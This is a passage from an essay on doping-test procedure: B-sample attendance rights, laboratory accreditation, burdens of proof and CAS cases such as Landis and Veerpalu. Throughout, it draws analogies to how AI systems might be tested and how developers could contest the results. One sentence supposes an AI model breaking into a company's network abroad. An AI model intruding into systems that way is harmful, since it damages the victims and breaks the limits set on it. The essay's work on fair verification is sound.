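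The argument for discarding the result is weakest at its final step. An athlete who was not there cannot fairly be required to prove that the opening went wrong, but the organisation might still be able to prove that it went right, using a video or an independent witness who watched the whole thing. A tribunal could also penalise the organisation's carelessness in some other way, for instance by awarding costs to the athlete. To justify discarding the result, one must also believe that athletes are owed the chance to attend even when it would have changed nothing.

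### Accuracy or fairness

Even if only accuracy matters, having the athlete in the laboratory can be useful. The athlete might spot a damaged seal or a wrong code, and staff may take more care when they know someone is watching.

These benefits are real but too small to justify the rule in Varis. Suppose, for illustration, that staff mishandle one opening in every 1,000. Discarding the results of 1,000 openings that no athlete had the chance to attend would remove one doubtful result and 999 sound ones. Even the doubtful result would often be correct, because a mishandled B sample gives a false confirmation only if it picks up the same drug that the laboratory found in A. If accuracy were the only concern, an independent witness would do just as well as the athlete, and probably better, because the witness would have less at stake and perhaps some practice.

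The other justification is that the athlete is a party to the case and should not have to take the accuser's word for what happened to the bottle. In a passage of the Tchachina award that the later panel quoted, CAS objected to treating the athlete "as the object of the doping test procedure not its subject". If that is the reason, a witness cannot replace an athlete who wanted to come and was never invited, and it does not matter whether the athlete would have noticed anything.

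An athlete who attends but understands none of the chemistry can still contribute to accuracy at the start of the visit, since anyone can check a seal and compare two numbers. If the athlete sees nothing wrong and signs to say so, the signature also helps the organisation, because the athlete will then find it hard to argue that someone had tampered with the bottle beforehand. Staying to watch the machine run for several hours adds almost nothing to accuracy, so for that purpose the athlete would do better to send a chemist.

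On the fairness view, proper notice and a real opportunity to attend satisfy the athlete's right. Defendants have a right to attend their own trials whether or not they understand the law. An athlete who is invited and stays at home has no complaint, which fits with how CAS treats these cases. In Wen's case, CAS objected that nobody had told her about the test or offered her the chance to attend.

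But this athlete is a problem for the fairness view too. The visit provided nothing that a polite letter from the laboratory would not have, except perhaps a sense of being treated with respect. That has some value, but an organisation could easily grant it while leaving the athlete no better able to contest the result. The right becomes much more useful when the athlete can bring an expert and get the data afterwards. An AI developer's engineers, by contrast, might understand the test better than the tester does, so letting them watch would be worth more, but there would also be more reason to worry about what they might do in the room.

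The cases fit the fairness view better. Concern for accuracy can hardly explain why CAS discarded a furosemide result that the gymnast herself did not contest. But fairness does not explain why WADA insists on a witness when the athlete has freely decided not to come. If attendance mattered only as something owed to the athlete, the laboratory could open the bottle without a witness. The witness protects the evidence for anyone who may have to rely on it later, including the organisation. It seems better to treat the athlete's right to attend and the witness requirement as separate protections, although both involve someone watching the laboratory open the bottle.

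### When guilty athletes benefit

The older CAS cases can be criticized for letting athletes keep titles for reasons unrelated to whether they doped. Wen had two positive results from the same sample and kept her gold medal. If she did take clenbuterol, the judokas she beat in Rotterdam were harmed by their own federation's mistake, which they could not have prevented.

Defenders of the rule can answer that it is very easy to follow. The organisation has to tell the athlete when and where the test will happen and make a reasonable effort to find a suitable date, and only the organisation can do this. If CAS excused a failure to do so whenever there was strong evidence of guilt, it would excuse nearly every failure, because every athlete in this position already has a positive A sample. The organisation may also be able to charge the athlete with use based on other evidence. Tchachina's case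 predates the Code, but it shows that a case can still stand without the urine test if there is an admission and a bottle of contaminated pills.

This answer assumes that the organisation wants to win its case. A national body that wanted to protect a champion could fail to invite the athlete to the opening of the B sample. WADA could appeal, but the sample would already have been opened without the athlete and permanently spoiled as evidence. Nothing in the awards suggests that this happened to Tchachina, Varis or Wen. The risk would be more serious in AI, where a government might be testing a company that it depends on for its own defence.

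WADA has since softened the consequences of failing to notify the athlete of the opening of the B sample. Under Article 3.2.3 of the 2021 Code, this failure does not automatically invalidate the result. The athlete must first establish that it could reasonably have caused the positive finding. The organisation must then prove that it did not. WADA's comment on the article gives the example of showing that an independent witness observed the opening and analysis and saw nothing irregular.

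This comes close to writing the accuracy view into the rules. A federation that repeated the judo federation's mistake under this article, but had put an independent witness in the laboratory, would have a decent argument for keeping its result. The panel in Wen's case stressed that clear compliance with the rules by organisations is fundamental under strict liability, but that point is somewhat weaker once the rules specify what should happen when an organisation breaks this one. The idea that the athlete is a subject and not an object does not depend on the Code's wording in the same way. But a panel that wanted to discard a result on that basis would now have to explain why the Code's remedy was not enough.

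## Accredited laboratories and the presumption that they are right

The 2027 rules leave such a panel little discretion. The Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 3*, New Zealand's version of the Code's rules of proof, includes a comment that athletes cannot overturn a result just by calling a breach "fundamental". Panels also presume that a WADA-accredited laboratory did its work properly, and an athlete who disagrees must first find a mistake. Whether this is fair depends partly on what a laboratory must do to gain and keep accreditation.

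### How a laboratory gets in

The world had 30 WADA-accredited laboratories on 10 February 2026, according to German Sport University Cologne's *Doping Control*. China Daily's *Shanghai Anti-Doping Lab earns WADA accreditation* (2025) reports that the Shanghai laboratory's accreditation in December 2025 made China the fourth country with two, after the United States, Germany and Spain. A2LA, an American body that accredits laboratories of many kinds, says WADA limits the number in each economy.

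WADA's 2027 ISL sets conditions for the country as well as the laboratory. The country must have a national anti-doping programme that collects at least 3,000 samples a year, have ratified UNESCO's convention against doping, and pay its annual contribution to WADA. The laboratory needs written promises of three years' funding and of 3,000 samples a year. WADA may still turn it down if the region doesn't need another laboratory.

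A laboratory that WADA accepts spends up to three years as a candidate and up to three more on probation. As a candidate, it analyses at least ten blind samples, whose contents WADA does not disclose to it. On probation, it analyses at least 15 more over about a year, then another 15 in a final test with a seven-day deadline. WADA also inspects the premises at both stages. For the first year after accreditation, the laboratory must get a second opinion from another accredited laboratory before it reports a positive result.

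The laboratory also needs accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories of all kinds. A separate national or commercial body grants this after checking the laboratory's methods, staff and record-keeping. Once a method falls within the laboratory's ISO accreditation, WADA treats it as fit for purpose. The laboratory then does not have to produce its validation records or its scores on WADA's test samples to support a finding, so an athlete may never find out how often it gets that test wrong.

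### Independent of whom?

WADA does not allow an anti-doping organisation, a sports body or a ministry of sport to run a laboratory. The laboratory must control its own budget, hiring, equipment and results. It may still accept grants from governments and sports organisations if it accounts for them properly.

Anti-doping organisations are also the laboratory's customers. If they send it fewer than 3,000 samples a year, WADA may suspend it, and it must survey their satisfaction every year by questionnaire. Its scientists will testify as experts when an anti-doping organisation, WADA or a hearing panel asks, but they may not testify for athletes or their lawyers. None of this shows that laboratories favour the prosecution, and one with a reputation for false positives would soon have no customers. But an athlete could reasonably feel that the laboratory works for the other side.

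Pressure from a government is harder to rule out. WADA requires laboratories to be independent of any organisation that could put undue pressure on them. That includes security services, but WADA can check who appoints a laboratory's director much more easily than it can detect private pressure on the director.

### What test samples can reveal

Accredited laboratories continue to receive test samples. Barroso (2023), who works on laboratories at WADA, describes two kinds. Blind samples arrive in three rounds a year, with five samples in each, and the staff know that they are test samples. Double-blind samples look exactly like athletes' samples, and anti-doping organisations deliver them with the ordinary work. Double-blind samples test daily practice better, because staff are likely to take more care with a sample if they know that WADA is checking it. AIMS, an alliance of sports federations,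 reported in 2021 that each laboratory should analyse at least 20 test samples a year.

This is enough to expose a bad laboratory but not to measure a rare error. Suppose a laboratory analyses 20 clean samples in a year and gets them all right. Its false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%, since a laboratory with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes. If 30 laboratories did this for ten years, their 6,000 correct results would show, with the same confidence, only that their average false-positive rate was no higher than one in 2,000. In practice that limit would be higher, because many test samples contain drugs and so cannot produce a false positive for them. An error that affects one clean sample in 10,000 would probably go unnoticed for decades. The B test matters even in a good laboratory because accreditation cannot rule out errors this rare.

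### Suspension and revocation

If a laboratory reports a false positive that has consequences for an athlete, WADA's expert group must recommend the laboratory's immediate provisional suspension, or at least a ban on the method concerned. The laboratory stops the affected work and tells its customers. It has ten days to fix the fault, or 48 hours during a major event.

WADA may also suspend a laboratory that reports two false positives on test samples within 12 months, or three if the count includes athletes' samples. The thresholds for false negatives are three and four, so WADA is somewhat less tolerant of accusing innocent athletes than of missing guilty ones. Errors count separately only if their causes were unrelated. A laboratory can appeal a suspension to CAS unless it accepted the recommendation.

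These penalties give staff a strong reason to get the A result right. They may also give staff a reason to want the B result to match, because a negative B result goes straight to WADA and starts an investigation that could end with the laboratory's suspension.

Africa's only accredited laboratory, in Bloemfontein, South Africa, lost its status in stages. In September 2023 WADA stopped it from using one method, which measures carbon isotopes to tell synthetic steroids from natural ones. In March 2024 WADA suspended the whole laboratory for six months on the recommendation of its expert group, according to TimesLIVE's *Anti-doping laboratory in Bloemfontein gets shut down again* (2024). Newsday reported that WADA revoked the accreditation in May 2025 because the laboratory had been unable to fix "multiple nonconformities" with the required standards. During the suspension, other laboratories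 were to take the athletes' samples while Bloemfontein continued its ISO/IEC 17025 work, according to Loader (2024), writing for the university that hosts the laboratory, so it evidently still met that general standard after it had stopped meeting WADA's.

WADA found the problems and acted on them, but the laboratory remained accredited for about five months after WADA restricted one of its methods. An athlete who tested positive there in January 2024 by a different method would still have faced a presumption that the staff had followed the rules.

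### What each side has to prove

Under Article 3 of the Code, the organisation bringing the case must establish the violation to the comfortable satisfaction of the hearing panel, bearing in mind how serious the allegation is. This standard is higher than "more likely than not" but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the Code does not give a percentage for it. A comment in the Sport Integrity Commission's text compares it to the standard most countries apply to professional misconduct, for instance when a doctor could lose a licence.

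Two presumptions make the organisation's task easier. The first is that a method or decision limit is scientifically valid if WADA approved it after consulting the relevant scientists, or if it has gone through peer review. An athlete can try to rebut this on a balance of probabilities, but must first notify WADA and explain the challenge. Within ten days of receiving the notice and the case file, WADA may join the proceedings or submit evidence. At CAS, it can also require the panel to appoint a scientific expert. An athlete who challenges a method may therefore have to argue against both the organisation that brought the charge and the agency that approved the test.

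For some drugs, WADA tells laboratories not to report amounts below a minimum level. An athlete whose sample tested above that level may not argue in defense that the true amount was below it.

The other presumption is that the laboratory handled and analysed the sample as the ISL requires. To rebut it, the athlete must establish on a balance of probabilities that the laboratory departed from the ISL and that the departure could reasonably have caused the finding. If the athlete does so, the organisation must prove to the panel's comfortable satisfaction that the departure did not cause the finding.

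The presumption is sensible because without it the organisation would have to prove that every pipette was clean in every case, including the many where nobody has reason to doubt it. The athlete can ask for the documentation package and look for a specific problem. The rule works less well for errors that leave no trace in the records and for mistakes that staff can make while following the ISL perfectly. To contest those, an athlete has to challenge the method or persuade the panel that the evidence as a whole falls short.

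### One case, four endings

Suppose the laboratory reports the steroid stanozolol in both of the cyclist's samples. Each confirmation run must include a negative control, which is urine known to contain none of the drug. If the drug appears in the control, something in the laboratory is contaminating the samples. The cyclist's expert reads the documentation package and finds no negative control in either the A or the B run. In both runs, pure stanozolol went through the machine just before the cyclist's urine and may have left residue.

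At the hearing, the laboratory might produce the missing results from a misfiled folder. The cyclist would then have shown no relevant departure from the ISL, so the presumption would still apply and the violation would stand.

The cyclist could also prove a departure that had no effect on the test result. WADA requires laboratories to carry at least $2 million of liability insurance. If the negative controls were found but the insurance had lapsed, the laboratory would have breached the ISL, but the lapse could not have caused the positive result for stanozolol. The doping violation would stand, though WADA might raise the lapse with the laboratory.

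If the controls were missing, the cyclist would probably have shifted the burden to the organisation. The organisation would then look for evidence that residue was not the cause. It might show that the cyclist's urine contained metabolites of stanozolol, which a vial of the pure drug would not contain. If that satisfied the panel, the violation would stand despite the laboratory's mistake.

But if the laboratory identified only stanozolol itself, and nobody can now say whether the machine was clean, the organisation would not have met its burden. The charge of presence would fail, even though the cyclist had not proved contamination. As with a negative B sample, the organisation could still charge the cyclist with use if it had other evidence.

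The standards fit together a little oddly in the last two versions. A panel might think there was a 10% chance that residue caused the finding. That seems enough for "could reasonably have caused", which is a lower standard than "probably caused". But the panel might also be comfortably satisfied by the 90% chance that residue was not the cause, without hearing anything more from the organisation. The shift in the burden helps the cyclist only if the panel insists on evidence about what happened in the laboratory, as the drafters presumably intended.

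### Should the same laboratory test both bottles?

WADA lets a different laboratory test the B sample only in exceptional circumstances. It gives no reason alongside the rule, but there are several good ones.

A disagreement between the A and B samples is easier to interpret when both are tested with the same equipment and method. If A is positive and B is negative, the cause is probably in the bottles or the handling. If a different laboratory tests B, the cause could also be a less sensitive instrument. Suppose the first laboratory detects a faint trace 99% of the time and the second 90%. Of 1,000 guilty athletes who asked for the B test, about 100 would escape a charge of presence at the second laboratory, compared with about 10 at the first. Athletes who could choose the laboratory would have a reason to choose the least sensitive one.

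Urine samples may degrade in transit, be held up in customs or arrive with a gap in their chain of custody. Newsday raised the concern about degradation when the Bloemfontein laboratory closed and African samples had to go to countries such as Qatar and Portugal. Some specialised methods may also be available in only a few laboratories.

The argument that a second laboratory is unnecessary because all 30 have passed the same tests is less convincing. If the laboratories are interchangeable, sending the B sample to another one should do little harm, and if they aren't, the athlete has a good reason to want a different one.

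The rule leaves in place any error that belongs to the laboratory, such as a mislabelled reference sample or a habit of reading faint bands as positive too readily. In the earlier illustration, 2,000 innocent athletes tested positive in both bottles because of a shared cause. If half of those false positives came from errors inside the laboratory, a different laboratory would clear about 1,000 of the athletes, and it would have no earlier result of its own to defend.

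WADA already allows outside checks when a laboratory has reported false positives. It may send that laboratory's other positive samples elsewhere for reanalysis focused on the same method, even while cases are pending and without the athletes' consent, as long as it does not use the new results against them. A cheaper compromise for ordinary cases would be to keep the B sample where it is and send the raw data from both tests to a scientist at another laboratory. That would catch a misread band, which Peter Bol's experts alleged, but not a mislabelled reference sample.

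### Two systems that use a second laboratory

American truck drivers, pilots, train crews and other transport workers in safety-sensitive jobs give split urine specimens under a federal regulation, 49 CFR Part 40. A doctor called a medical review officer checks any positive result and tells the worker, who then has 72 hours to ask for a test of the second bottle. The first laboratory must send that bottle to another laboratory certified by the federal health department. The employer must make sure the test goes ahead even if the worker cannot pay for it, but may ask the worker for the money back later.

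The second laboratory looks for the drug at any level it can detect, ignoring the first laboratory's cutoff. This avoids clearing someone only because the amount fell slightly in storage. It also prevents a worker close to the limit, like an athlete who tests positive for salbutamol, from using the second test to show that the amount was below it. If the second laboratory does not find the drug, the review officer normally cancels the result. American workers get a more independent second test than athletes do, but they have less chance to see it because the regulation gives them no right to watch at either laboratory.

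When international inspectors take samples at a site under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may keep a portion of each one or take duplicates, and may have someone present when the inspectors analyse samples there. If the samples go elsewhere, at least two laboratories must analyse them, whether or not the state asks for a second analysis. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, chooses these laboratories from those it has designated after proficiency tests.

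| Design | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| WADA: same laboratory, athlete may attend | Mix-ups and contamination affecting one bottle | Errors and motives that belong to the laboratory remain |
| US transport: different certified laboratory, on request | Those mix-ups, plus many errors particular to the first laboratory | Shipping, and possible differences in sensitivity |
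| Chemical weapons: at least two designated laboratories, and the state may keep duplicates | Errors at one laboratory, and tampering or substitution after collection | More laboratory work on every sample sent away, and no automatic answer if the laboratories disagree |

A state with a duplicate sample can run its own tests and challenge a false result, but a clean result from its own laboratory would persuade few people. The duplicate would be more useful if both sides had sealed it when it was collected, so that a laboratory they both trusted could open it later. Requiring two laboratories to agree makes it easier to miss a real violation. If each detects a chemical 95% of the time and their misses are independent, both will detect it only about 90% of the time.

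After the nerve-agent poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the British government asked the OPCW to take its own samples. The OPCW's designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Russia, which Britain had accused of the attack, then claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found a different agent, called BZ. The OPCW replied that a chemical used to make BZ had been in a control sample unrelated to Salisbury, which the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared to check the quality of the work. Adding controls to the samples in a live case is a good way to test a laboratory when accuracy matters most, but in this dispute the control also gave Russia a basis for challenging the result.

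Russia had no duplicate sample to test its claim, because the right to one belongs to the state where the inspectors take the samples, which was Britain. If an AI model broke into a company's network in another country, many of the records would likewise be on the victim's computers. A rule copied from the Convention would then give the duplicates to the victim's government rather than to the accused developer.

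## Challenges to test reliability at the Court of Arbitration for Sport

An athlete who tests positive in both bottles can still challenge the result's reliability at CAS. The athlete may argue that the laboratory made a mistake, that the method does not work even when staff follow it perfectly, or that the method works but WADA set the threshold for a positive result without enough data.

Testing the B sample can resolve only complaints about laboratory mistakes, and only if staff don't repeat the mistake. A faulty method or a limit set too low will usually affect both samples in the same way.

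### Floyd Landis and the French laboratory

The American cyclist Floyd Landis finished first in the 2006 Tour de France. The French national anti-doping laboratory tested the urine he gave after Stage 17 and reported synthetic testosterone in the A sample and then in the B sample.

The laboratory used two tests. The first measures the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, a similar hormone, and a ratio of 4:1 or more is suspicious. The second, the carbon isotope test, checks whether the testosterone is synthetic. Manufacturers make synthetic testosterone from soy or yams, which contain unusually little carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon. The laboratory compares the carbon-13 level in testosterone's breakdown products with the level in a hormone that testosterone doping does not affect. WADA counted a gap of 3 parts per thousand as positive, but the laboratory added 0.8 for measurement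 error and so required a gap of more than 3.8.

These are the gaps listed in the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2007/A/1394 Floyd Landis v. USADA* (2008), the award that ended the case:

| Breakdown product | A sample | B sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5-alpha-androstanediol | 6.14 | 6.39 |
| Androsterone | 3.99 | 3.15 |
| Etiocholanolone | 2.58 | 2.02 |
| 5-beta-androstanediol | 2.15 | 2.65 |

Only one of the four was clearly over the line in both samples, but WADA required only one.

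The US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) brought the charge, and a panel of three arbitrators heard it first, in California. The panel was split in its decision of September 2007, the American Arbitration Association's *USADA vs Floyd Landis*. The majority dismissed the charge based on the testosterone ratio because the laboratory had not established the ratio in accordance with the ISL, but they upheld the carbon isotope charge and banned Landis for two years. The dissenting arbitrator criticised staff for not checking three ions, the charged fragments that identify a substance, in the ratio test. The dissenter also thought the laboratory's documents had too many errors to support any positive finding.

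CAS reheard the case from the beginning in March 2008, and by then only the carbon isotope result mattered. Landis's lawyers made more than a dozen complaints about the laboratory, but the panel found that none amounted to a departure from the ISL.

Perhaps the most interesting complaint concerned manual integration, in which a technician adjusts on a screen where each peak in the machine's readings starts and ends. These adjustments change the result, and Landis's expert called them subjective. During the first case, the laboratory had reprocessed its original data files in front of experts from both sides and Francesco Botrè, a neutral adviser appointed by the arbitrators. Staff repeated the manual integration and processed the data in three other ways that Landis's experts had requested. They could not reproduce their original figures exactly, but the relevant gap stayed above 3 every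 time, in both samples.

This is good evidence because the result was still positive without the step that Landis objected to. It could not have exposed an error made before the machine started recording, such as a contaminated vial, but a B test can catch some of those errors.

The appeal was also hard to win because the Court of Arbitration for Sport panel judged the laboratory only by the ISL as written. Landis's experts thought a good laboratory should meet stricter standards, but the panel considered that irrelevant. The panel also let laboratory staff fill gaps in the records with testimony. The record of a routine check of the machine was found in another box after the first decision. Technicians had recorded over some control runs, once because someone had forgotten to close a valve. The panel accepted these explanations, though it conceded that the evidence showed "less than ideal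 laboratory practices" in some instances.

That may seem generous to the laboratory, but Landis's side weakened its own case by alleging fraud and forgery without evidence. One of its experts also submitted a statement that repeated whole passages from the lawyers' brief, including their errors. Landis admitted in 2010 that he had doped for much of his career.

### Challenging the method

CAS has been reluctant to find that an established method doesn't work. Yuliya Chepalova, the Russian skier whose case also concerned the right to watch the B test, challenged her positive result for EPO. In *CAS 2010/A/2041 Y. v. Fédération Internationale de Ski (FIS)* (2010), the panel held that WADA did not have to validate the test again after adding criteria for newer types of EPO. Laboratories had used the underlying method for years, and earlier panels had repeatedly accepted it. The panel also held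 that laboratories did not have to confirm every positive result with a second method that separates proteins by mass instead of acidity.

Years of use are weaker evidence of a method's reliability than they seem, because a laboratory rarely learns that an athlete who tested positive was clean. A method could produce occasional false positives for a long time without anyone finding out. Approval by earlier panels also adds little, unless those panels saw data on the method's error rate.

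### How WADA set the growth hormone limits

Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier with two Olympic gold medals, gave a blood sample in January 2011. The laboratory in Cologne reported synthetic growth hormone in both the A and B samples, and the International Ski Federation banned him for three years.

The body releases growth hormone in pulses, so the amount in the blood can vary 500-fold and a single measurement is of little use. But the natural hormone comes in several forms in fairly steady proportions, and the injected version has only one. Injections raise the share of that form, so laboratories measure its ratio to the other forms. They use two chemical kits, each with its own limit, and a test is positive only if the ratio exceeds both limits in both samples.

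WADA wanted limits that only one clean athlete in 10,000 would exceed. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation*, WADA started with 300 blood samples from the 2009 athletics world championships and the German anti-doping agency. It excluded samples with very little hormone, which left 109 Caucasian and 45 African male samples for kit 1, and 117 and 48 for kit 2. The African group tended to have higher ratios, so WADA used it to set the limits for all men. This was cautious, but it meant that the limits rested on fewer than 50 samples per kit.

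A set of 45 samples has less than a 0.5% chance of including even one result as high as the one-in-10,000 level. WADA therefore had to fit a curve to its results and calculate where the top 0.01% would begin.

The choice of curve matters a great deal at that point. WADA considered the lognormal and the gamma. Suppose the average ratio is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.2. On a lognormal curve, 5% of people are above 1.36 and 0.01% are above 2.05. On a gamma curve with the same average and spread, the figures are 1.35 and 1.92. One could hardly tell the curves apart from a sample of 45, but with the 0.01% cutoffs, a reading of 1.95 would be positive on the gamma curve and negative on the lognormal.

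WADA chose the lognormal curve in 2009 because it gave higher limits. It then checked those limits in two more studies. One added 711 samples from men for kit 1 but only 38 for kit 2. The other, which WADA finished after Veerpalu's test, had 1,297 for kit 1 and 352 for kit 2. The lognormal curve didn't fit these results, so WADA switched to the gamma curve and concluded that the published limits were, if anything, too lenient.

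The CAS panel accepted the test but not the limits. It thought there were too few samples, especially for kit 2, for which WADA had results from only 142 samples when it published the limits in June 2010. The panel could not tell exactly which samples WADA had excluded as suspicious, or why. WADA's experts had also said they used the lognormal curve throughout, and the ski federation corrected this only when it answered the panel's second round of written questions. It appeared to the panel that keeping the lognormal curve in the later studies would have produced significantly higher limits.

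The exclusions are a problem because nobody can be sure that a reference group is clean. If WADA leaves doped athletes in, the limit is too high and other doped athletes escape detection. Removing a clean athlete whose ratio is naturally high makes the limit too low, and the next such athlete may test positive.

Veerpalu's B sample had measured 2.00 on kit 2, against a limit of 1.68. The panel could not rule out that the correct limit was higher than his reading, so in March 2013 it overturned the ban. CTV News' *Olympic ski champion Andrus Veerpalu wins appeal on doping ban* quotes a court statement that many factors still suggested he had taken growth hormone. Owen's *Human growth hormone testing poised to resume* reports that routine testing for the hormone then stopped for more than a year.

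### What a larger study changed

WADA asked statisticians in Montreal and Paris to recalculate the limits. They used 21,943 results from routine tests between 2009 and 2013, including 10,155 from men tested with kit 1 and 5,092 from men tested with kit 2. They excluded nine athletes who had admitted doping or accepted a ban, and explained why. They kept the readings of three men who were contesting their results, however extreme those readings were. A journal accepted the work after peer review.

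The limit for men on kit 1 stayed the same, but the limit on kit 2 rose by about 11%, so the panel had been right to worry about kit 2. A clean athlete with a ratio of 1.75 on that kit would have been over the old limit and under the new one. Veerpalu's readings were above both limits, so with better data he would probably have lost the case.

| | Kit 1 | Kit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for men, 2010 | 1.81 | 1.68 |
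| Limit for men, 2014 | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| Veerpalu, A / B | 2.62 / 2.73 | 3.07 / 2.00 |
| Sinkewitz, A / B | 2.45 / 3.16 | 2.43 / 2.34 |
| Lallukka, A / B | 3.74 / 3.44 | 2.82 / 2.65 |

The Asser International Sports Law Blog describes the Veerpalu precedent as "a rallying flag" for athletes suspected of using growth hormone. Patrick Sinkewitz, a German cyclist, tried to rely on it and lost in February 2014. His panel called Veerpalu's result borderline and Sinkewitz's clearly abnormal. But the panel compared Veerpalu's 2.00 on kit 2 with 1.81, the limit for the other kit, so Veerpalu's result was less borderline than the panel suggested.

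Juha Lallukka, a Finnish cross-country skier, had more success at first. Two Finnish tribunals cleared him because of the Veerpalu award, and WADA appealed. In the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2014/A/3488 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Juha Lallukka* (2014), the panel found that the new study had resolved each of the earlier panel's concerns. It relied on the study's size, the independence of the two teams and the peer review, and said it was not its job to repeat the statisticians' work.

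Lallukka objected that WADA was using limits from 2014 to judge blood from 2011. The panel replied that a limit is evidence of doping and does not define the offence, so the principle against retroactive rules did not apply. The ruling did him little harm, because he was far above the old limits too. A developer might raise the same objection if testers used an AI evaluation to accuse it and only afterwards worked out the evaluation's error rate.

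WADA also pointed to a test from August 2012, when Lallukka's ratio on kit 1 was only 1.86. The panel noted that he had not explained the fall from 3.74 in 2011. A ratio of 1.86 is slightly above the limit for that kit, although a high reading on one kit is not enough for a positive test. If 1.86 was his natural level, it was unusually close to the limit, but his 2011 reading was twice as high.

The study faced almost no opposition in this case. Lallukka said he couldn't afford to investigate it. CAS had given him legal aid for travel and for experts at a hearing, but it refused his request for more, and he asked the panel to decide without a hearing. He did not comment on the final paper when the panel invited him to. The award is therefore weak evidence of whether the limits would have withstood a challenge by a well-funded statistician.

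### False positives among thousands of tests

The American statistician Donald Berry criticized doping tests more generally in *The science of doping*, a commentary published in Nature in August 2008, a few weeks after Landis lost his appeal. Landis had given eight of the roughly 126 samples from the 2006 Tour de France. If a test wrongly flags 1% of clean samples, a clean rider who gives eight has about an 8% chance of at least one false positive. Among 126 clean samples, the chance of at least one is 72%. Berry complained that nobody had published the studies needed to establish the actual false-positive rate. Arne Ljungqvist and colleagues from WADA defended the agency's standards in the same journal later that year.

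The share of positive results that come from innocent people also depends on how many athletes dope. Suppose laboratories test 10,000 athletes once each and detect half of those who doped.

| False positives among clean athletes | Innocent share of positives if 1% have doped | Innocent share if 0.1% have doped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 66% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 17% |

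If doping is rare enough, most athletes who test positive are innocent, even when the test is wrong only once in 1,000 times. A regulator that screened thousands of AI systems for a rare breach would have the same problem.

The growth hormone results give some idea of the test's real false-positive rate. By the time of Veerpalu's case, laboratories had run more than 10,000 tests and reported 12 positives. Even if all 12 athletes were innocent, the false-positive rate would be at most about one in 830. The ski federation argued that at least eight of the results were correct, because four athletes had admitted using the hormone, three had accepted the finding without protest and one had a medical exemption for it. Veerpalu replied that athletes may confess to get a shorter ban, or may lack the money to contest the result. If eight results were right and four wrong, the rate would be about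 one in 2,500, four times what WADA claimed. Twelve positives are too few to establish whether WADA's figure was right.

Berry's argument does not show that Landis was innocent, and it is limited because a false-positive rate covers every result over the threshold, however far over. Landis's largest gap was over 6 in both samples, when 3.8 would have been enough for a positive. Clean athletes should produce gaps that large much less often than gaps of 3.9, so a panel should ask how unusual the athlete's own figure is, roughly as the Sinkewitz panel did.

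Other evidence against Landis came from his seven other samples from the Tour, which had all passed the ratio test. During the first case, the laboratory applied the carbon isotope test to the B bottles and reported four positives. If each test had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, four or more of the seven would be false positives about once in three million times. But the same laboratory did all the tests, so the errors might not have been independent, and CAS did not rely on these results.

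### Documents, experts and money

Most challenges start with the documentation package. Veerpalu requested his on 13 April 2011 and received it two days later. His side sent the laboratory technical questions about its quality controls, and staff answered them and corrected a transcription error in the package. But a package covers the work on one athlete's sample, so it could not show how WADA had calculated the limits. Much of that information emerged only because the CAS panel kept asking.

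Raw data can be harder to get. USADA told the panel in Landis's case that no laboratory had ever produced its electronic data files in a doping case. The ISL did not require laboratories to hand over their operating procedures or general quality records. Chepalova had to ask repeatedly for the original gel images in her case and any processed versions. The ski federation provided them within ten days of CAS ordering it to. An athlete can therefore obtain much of the evidence, but usually needs an expert who knows what to ask for.

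In 2017 Erik Boye and three colleagues, who later worked on Peter Bol's defence, argued in EMBO Reports that anti-doping work must be transparent and follow good scientific practice to earn public trust. WADA's second growth hormone study came much closer to this standard than its first, because outsiders could read how the statisticians had reached the limits.

Athletes have difficulty finding an expert because scientists at accredited laboratories are banned from testifying for them. Landis's lawyers argued that the ethics code in force at the time made these scientists biased witnesses. The dissenting arbitrator in his first case called WADA's use of the code an unnecessary obstacle to the search for truth. Christiane Ayotte, who ran the accredited laboratory in Montreal and testified against Landis, told CAS that she had never testified directly for an athlete challenging a result, but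 that it was absurd to suggest she would support a wrong one.

The panel believed her and gave her evidence extra weight because of her experience. It gave less weight to one of Landis's experts partly because he had never worked under the ISL. This puts athletes at a disadvantage, since the people with the most relevant experience tend to work in laboratories that will not let them testify for the defence. A neutral expert partly solves this problem, although Botrè also directed an accredited laboratory.

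An expert sent to watch the B test for the athlete can end up helping the laboratory's case. Douwe de Boer attended for Landis and signed a statement that the laboratory generally worked in a transparent and professional way. According to the technician, he said he did not need to see the manual integration and left the room while she did it. CAS ruled that Landis could still challenge that step, but it also cited de Boer's statement in the laboratory's favour.

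The World Athletics Disciplinary Tribunal heard *World Athletics and Hillary Kipchirchir Chepkwony* in April 2026. World Athletics had charged Chepkwony, a Kenyan distance runner, with using a prohibited substance or method because two blood samples from August 2024 contained unusually few young red blood cells compared with his other results. Cases like this have no B sample. Instead, the laboratory tests the same blood twice and checks that the readings agree, which would not reveal whether the blood had spoiled on the way there.

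Chepkwony argued that transport, storage and testing had made both samples unreliable. WADA's formula for part of this question requires that three times the average temperature in degrees Celsius, plus the number of hours between collection and analysis, be below 85. Blood kept at 5°C must be analysed in just under 70 hours, and blood kept at 15°C in just under 40. An athlete with the temperature log can check whether a sample met this limit. Chepkwony's expert twice suggested that someone had selected data to strengthen the case against the athlete. The tribunal found no basis for this and said that it could not rely on the expert, whose evidence was central to the defence.

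Challenging a test result at CAS can be expensive. *CAS delivers final blow to Landis legal challenge* (Zalewski, 2008) reports that CAS ordered Landis to pay USADA $100,000 in costs, and that the two sides had already spent several million dollars. Lallukka put his legal costs at about €29,000. A large AI company accused of crossing a red line could afford a defence like Landis's, but a small developer might only be able to afford one like Lallukka's.

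## What could serve as a sealed duplicate of an AI system

A developer that could afford a defence like Landis's would still need something to retest. An AI system has no obvious equivalent of an athlete's B bottle, because it consists of many files on many computers, and the developer can change any of them overnight.

### Why both sides accept the B bottle

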